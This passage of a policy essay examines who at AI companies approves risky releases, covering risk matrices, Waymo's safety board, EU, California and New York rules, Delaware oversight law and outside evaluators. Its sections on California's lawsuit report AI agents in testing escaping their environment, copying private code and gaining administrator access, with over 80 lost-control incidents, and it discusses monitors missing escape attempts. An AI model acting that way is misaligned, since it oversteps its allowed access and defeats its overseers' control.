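The clinic's agent deletes the wrong files in one task out of 500, which counts as occasional on the matrix. If the developer rates a lost appointment book as marginal damage, the risk is medium and the head of product can accept it. But a patient who misses treatment may die. If one wrong deletion in 1,000 leads to a death, the chance of a death is two in a million for each task, which is a serious risk that the chief executive has to sign for. If only one in 10,000 does, the risk is medium again. Nobody has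 measured how often a wrong deletion leads to a death, so who signs would depend on an evaluator's guess.

The ladder also needs a scale of severity, and AI companies have not agreed on one. The military standard puts one death and 10,000 deaths in the same top category. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The relaxed filter's 47 separate deaths a year would therefore be catastrophic under the military standard but too few to count as severe under OpenAI's framework. Neither scale has an obvious place for a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot, or for a model whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

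The developer must also choose whether to rate the probability of a death across the whole service or in a single conversation. Deaths from the relaxed filter are almost certain across the whole service, which makes the risk high and sends the decision to the board. The chance of a death in any one of the year's 5.2 billion conversations is about one in 110 million, which makes the risk medium and lets the head of product accept it. The developer should rate the whole service, because that is what it is changing. The military standard describes probability levels for a whole fleet as well as for a single item, but its numerical examples suit one aircraft better than a chatbot with millions of users.

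No one can reliably estimate the probability of rarer disasters, such as a new model helping to start an epidemic, because there is no record of past releases to base an estimate on. The military has a similar problem with software, because one program's failure rates are a poor guide to another's. MIL-STD-882E therefore also considers how much control the software has, and requires more thorough analysis and testing when it can act without a person. A developer could likewise hold an agent that deletes files by itself to a higher standard than one that only suggests deletions. It would then have to decide whether a user who has clicked "allow" forty times, and may no longer be reading the requests, still counts as a person in control.

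Frequent updates create another problem. If each of 100 updates raises the failure rate by 1%, no single one looks important, but together they multiply the rate by 2.7. A senior executive could accept a maximum failure rate for the year, and a named employee, like the Qualified Person, could certify that each update stays within it. The employee would have to compare each update with that fixed limit, not with the previous version, or the standard would drift as the O-ring standards did at NASA.

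The most serious gap is in outside oversight of the company. Regulators can revoke an airline's certificate and decide which medicines a Qualified Person may certify. A US developer needs no licence to release a model, though new laws impose some duties on developers. The chief executive could therefore choose the severity scale, employ the people who apply it and then accept the risk on behalf of strangers. In the military, a representative of the forces that will use a weapon must agree to the risk, but nobody represents strangers such as the relative whom a ChatGPT user might poison.

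### Waymo's Safety Board

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, makes a decision closer to a model release than a bank or a drug factory does, because it regularly puts new versions of partly unpredictable software among people who never agreed to take part. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company approves each version. Waymo (2025) says no other driverless-car company had published this much detail about its process.

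Waymo judges a release by 12 criteria, including predicted crash rates compared with human drivers, obedience to traffic rules, cybersecurity, and how the car behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Each testing method has a formal owner who recommends targets and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each round of testing, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results. Separate staff check the reasoning behind the process.

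The Safety Board can approve a release with limits on the total number of miles, how they are divided among cities and how quickly the new version reaches the fleet. This limits the harm from a mistake, but a small release won't reveal every fault. If a fault causes a crash once in 100,000 trips, Waymo has less than a 10% chance of seeing one in the first 10,000 trips, but should expect ten over a million. An AI developer could limit the number of users or conversations in the same way, but would also have to keep monitoring the model even if no problems appeared in the first week.

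Waymo has advantages that most AI developers lack. It can compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, while no one has a similar figure for bad advice from a friend or a search engine. It also chooses the cities where its cars operate, and a regulator can stop it from operating. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

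Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets and the names of the board's members. They write that no single criterion outranks the others, but that single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This flexibility is sensible when 12 measures conflict, but it also means that outsiders can't tell how bad a result has to be for the board to refuse a deployment, or which member would have to defend an approval. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already describes the board as handling problems that needed senior management, so the company has at least kept a clear final step for several years.

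### A launch poll in which one "no" holds

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies name a person, rather than a board, as the decision-maker. For each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision and what happened next. It would write the first parts of this record before acting. The public would get a summary with the decision-maker's name, while an independent supervisor would keep the names of those who objected. If the decision went badly, reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, so a reasonable decision with a bad result would be defensible.

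They also point to the poll before a rocket launch, in which a controller asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch, even if the objector can't persuade the others. Suppose eight people vote on a dangerous model and each has a 30% chance of noticing the danger. If their judgments are independent, at least one will object 94% of the time, compared with 30% if only one person decides. But if each also has a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model, the poll will hold up about a third of safe releases. That is tolerable for a major release if most holds last a day or two, but it would be unworkable for updates that go out several times a week.

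A poll works only if it reaches the people with doubts and they voice them. Thiokol's engineers stayed silent when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with launching Challenger. A developer could avoid this by asking each evaluator for a written answer before the meeting and including the people who ran the tests as well as their managers.

The company also needs a rule for ending a hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that one "no" is enough, but their proposed record lets someone override a warning and names that person. These positions are consistent if a "no" delays the release until the objector withdraws it or a more senior person overrules it in writing. An evaluator can then force a decision but can't block the release permanently.

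Their evidence that this would make AI safer is thin. They list 50 older practices, from juries to Toyota's cord for stopping a production line, but they present these as illustrations and admit that each was designed for something slower than AI. They also accept that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

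These regimes require a name rather than just a job title because the person who approved a release may have left by the time anyone asks about it, and her successor can truthfully say that he wasn't there. Even if the company publishes only job titles, its own record should name the person who held the job that day and include her signature.

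## What law, courts and public pledges now require of AI developers

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither requires developers to record who approved a release. The European Union comes closer, because companies that follow its code of practice must make particular executives responsible for the most serious risks and explain to a regulator why they went ahead with a model.

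| | Must someone in particular decide? | Must the company record its reasons for a release? | Must it publish its process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Executives must own the risks, but the code doesn't specify who approves a release | Yes, in a report to the EU's AI Office | A summary, where the risks call for it |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, only summaries of its risk assessments | Yes |
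| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, much as in California | Yes |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | A committee may halt a release | No | No |
| White House accord | A board committee must oversee safety | No | No |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models could do harm on a very large scale, which it calls systemic risk. Companies can meet those duties by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), but they may choose another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

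Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to assign people to oversee its management of systemic risk, to own the risks, to monitor and support that work, and to give assurance that it is good enough. A large company is presumed to have done this if a board committee does the overseeing, executives such as the head of research or head of product own the risks, another executive with no responsibility for research or products does the monitoring, and someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

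The head of research might own the risk that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a chief risk officer might check her work. Her job is to produce models, which gives her a reason to play down the danger, but she also has the power to change the model. The code does not specify whether she, the chief risk officer or the chief executive must approve the release.

It is stricter about reasons. A company may go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable by criteria in its own framework. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must send the AI Office a report that justifies this judgment, lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how the company made the decision. If the AI Office trusts the company's good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but the company must still send its reasons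 without delay. The company must also keep a record of key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. An official who reads that "senior leadership" approved a model can therefore ask for the record of that decision, though the public will see a summary at most.

The same rules cover some decisions to relax restrictions. If loosening the biology filter materially undermined the original justification, the company would have to reassess the risks and update its report before users got the new version. The rules probably would not cover the drug-dose change, because a wrong dose for one child is not a systemic risk.

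### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

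*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires such a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but it doesn't have to identify who makes that decision. The company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model. Its framework defines what counts as a substantial modification, so the company has considerable say over which relaxed restrictions need a new report. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

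A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). This gives a company's promises some legal force, but it also rewards vague ones. A company that promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate breaks the law if it carries on, but it would run little of that risk if it had said only that it "may consider" a pause. Lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even the smallest company subject to the penalty earns more than $1 million a day, so a deliberate breach could cost it less than delaying by a day.

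The reporting rules are also narrow. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if someone died or was injured, or if the damage was enormous. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

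New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law drops that ban and follows California's more closely. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The ban would have required someone at each company to decide whether a risk was reasonable, and courts could have reviewed that decision. The final law, like California's, mostly requires a company to disclose its process and follow it.

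### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could have challenged the change in court, and both set conditions for not objecting.

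The non-profit OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The conditions also cover the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and gets the information its directors receive.

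OpenAI had already given this committee the power to delay releases, but could have withdrawn that power on its own. Since the restructuring, OpenAI would have to answer to two states if it did so. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

The committee's power to halt a release also comes late in a model's life. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents copied private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, according to an update from the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). This happened during a test, so halting a release would not have prevented it. The committee could have demanded a better-isolated test environment, but only if someone had told it that the existing one was weak.

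### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI over that attack and other incidents on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition, mainly for misleading the public about how carefully it tested its models. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. To support the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A judge may therefore have to weigh the benefits of a developer's decision against the harm to people who never agreed to it.

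California's complaint against OpenAI discloses that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had made public. The figure counts OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta also criticises OpenAI for leaving out or removing safeguards while it experiments with models. That practice isn't reckless in itself, because a developer can't learn what a model can do if the model refuses every dangerous task. The EU code requires companies to give some outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Bonta has a stronger argument when he alleges that OpenAI tested such models in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California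 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" for that reason.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, which supports OpenAI's objection that the suit is unfair but doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI also said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. But according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

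The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of two companies, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted the people each misleading statement reached. A court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta has asked the judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

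The title page of the complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes rather than SB 53, though the state can base an unfair competition claim on a breach of another law. The complaint names the foundation, the company and 100 unidentified "Does" as defendants, but no executives. If the case continues, the state's lawyers can demand documents and testimony about who judged the test environment secure. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

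### Suits over deaths, and who the families sue

Families who sue over a death usually argue both that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company was negligent. A family may win the product claim by proving that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the company failed to warn users, without showing who made the decision. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, so the family can use skipped tests and overruled warnings as evidence. Both claims require the family to prove that the defect or negligence caused the death, which is the point OpenAI disputes most strongly in the Raine case.

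Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In an early ruling in May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether anyone was at fault.

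Garcia had sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, personally. The Raines and several other families have sued Sam Altman along with OpenAI, and so has Florida. The suit announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI and Altman of hiding serious risks from the public and suppressing internal safety warnings. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

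To hold an executive personally liable in California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the executive directed or took part in the wrongdoing, or knew of a danger under his control and carelessly failed to address it. Altman's part in the plan to allow adult content would be easy to prove because he announced it himself. His part in the rewritten self-harm rules would be much harder to prove because no public document shows who approved them. Poor records may therefore protect executives from lawsuits by families their company has harmed, since a record of every approver would give those families evidence. Lawyers have good reason to warn clients about this risk, which is a serious obstacle to companies keeping such records voluntarily.

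Since January 2026, California has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in civil court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm or that it took reasonable care.

### What directors must monitor

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines when their shareholders can hold directors responsible for a failure of oversight. The main modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not require managers to report such problems to it, and did not regularly discuss food safety.

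A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors, and Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court replied that the directors themselves had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for keeping the board informed about food safety, because a company that makes only ice cream cannot survive unless its product is safe.

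A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. The shareholders said that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes and that the directors had no regular way to hear about safety problems. They also said the directors treated the first crash mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

To win such a case, shareholders must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. They can do this by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to create a system for reporting a central risk to the board, or that they knowingly ignored serious warnings from such a system. Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholders must first persuade the court that the board couldn't fairly decide whether to sue. The judge who set out this kind of claim in 1996 called it possibly the hardest in corporate law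 to win.

Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Insurers paid Boeing's settlement, and the money went to the company, not to the victims' families.

An AI company's directors would risk liability if they never discussed the safety of its models. The risk would be much lower if they had a committee that met every quarter to discuss it, even if the committee asked poor questions. Delaware's courts distinguish between failing to watch for illegal conduct and accepting a business risk that turns out badly. So if directors read an estimate that the relaxed filter will lead to 47 deaths a year, debate it and approve the change, they have probably met their duty of oversight, provided the change is legal. The duty gives directors a strong reason to find out about a risk, but it seldom lets a court decide whether they should have accepted it.

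SB 53 may extend the duty a little. The largest developers in California now break the law if they violate their own safety frameworks, so a board that never asks whether the company follows its framework neglects a legal risk as well as a technical one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous skills and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from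 the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The committee has no stated power to stop a release. It could ask for a faulty monitor to be repaired, but the accord doesn't specify whether the developer must delay the release until then. This may make little difference at OpenAI, where the foundation's committee can already halt a release. At other developers, a chief executive could promise to fix the monitor, release the model before doing so and still claim to have kept to the accord.

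Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. It is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord could still have legal effects that its signatories may not welcome. If an outside auditor writes to a board committee that the company's monitors miss half of all escape attempts, the directors can no longer claim they weren't told. Shareholders could later use the letter as evidence that the board knowingly ignored a warning. For this to happen, the auditor must be free to write such a letter and have enough access to know what to report.

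### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and said they would have "employee-like access". OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. In a detailed review of the terms, thezvi called the evaluators good choices and welcomed their work, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet the pledge.

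| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with a list of approved staff to talk to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
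| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who approaches them and isn't on Apollo's approved list. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, some employees may prefer not to approach the assessors.

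Those three researchers also criticised the programme. Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's public pledge. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

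Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve research team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its claims. But METR had itself set a higher standard in October, when it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

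OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They may also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Altman's pledge was not for a limited trial, though a company that wants to protect its trade secrets has good reason to begin with one.

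Apollo's terms for publishing its findings are better than its terms for talking to staff. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

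None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. But Transluce and OpenAI intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. It could then ask who saw a bad result and who decided to go ahead with the release.
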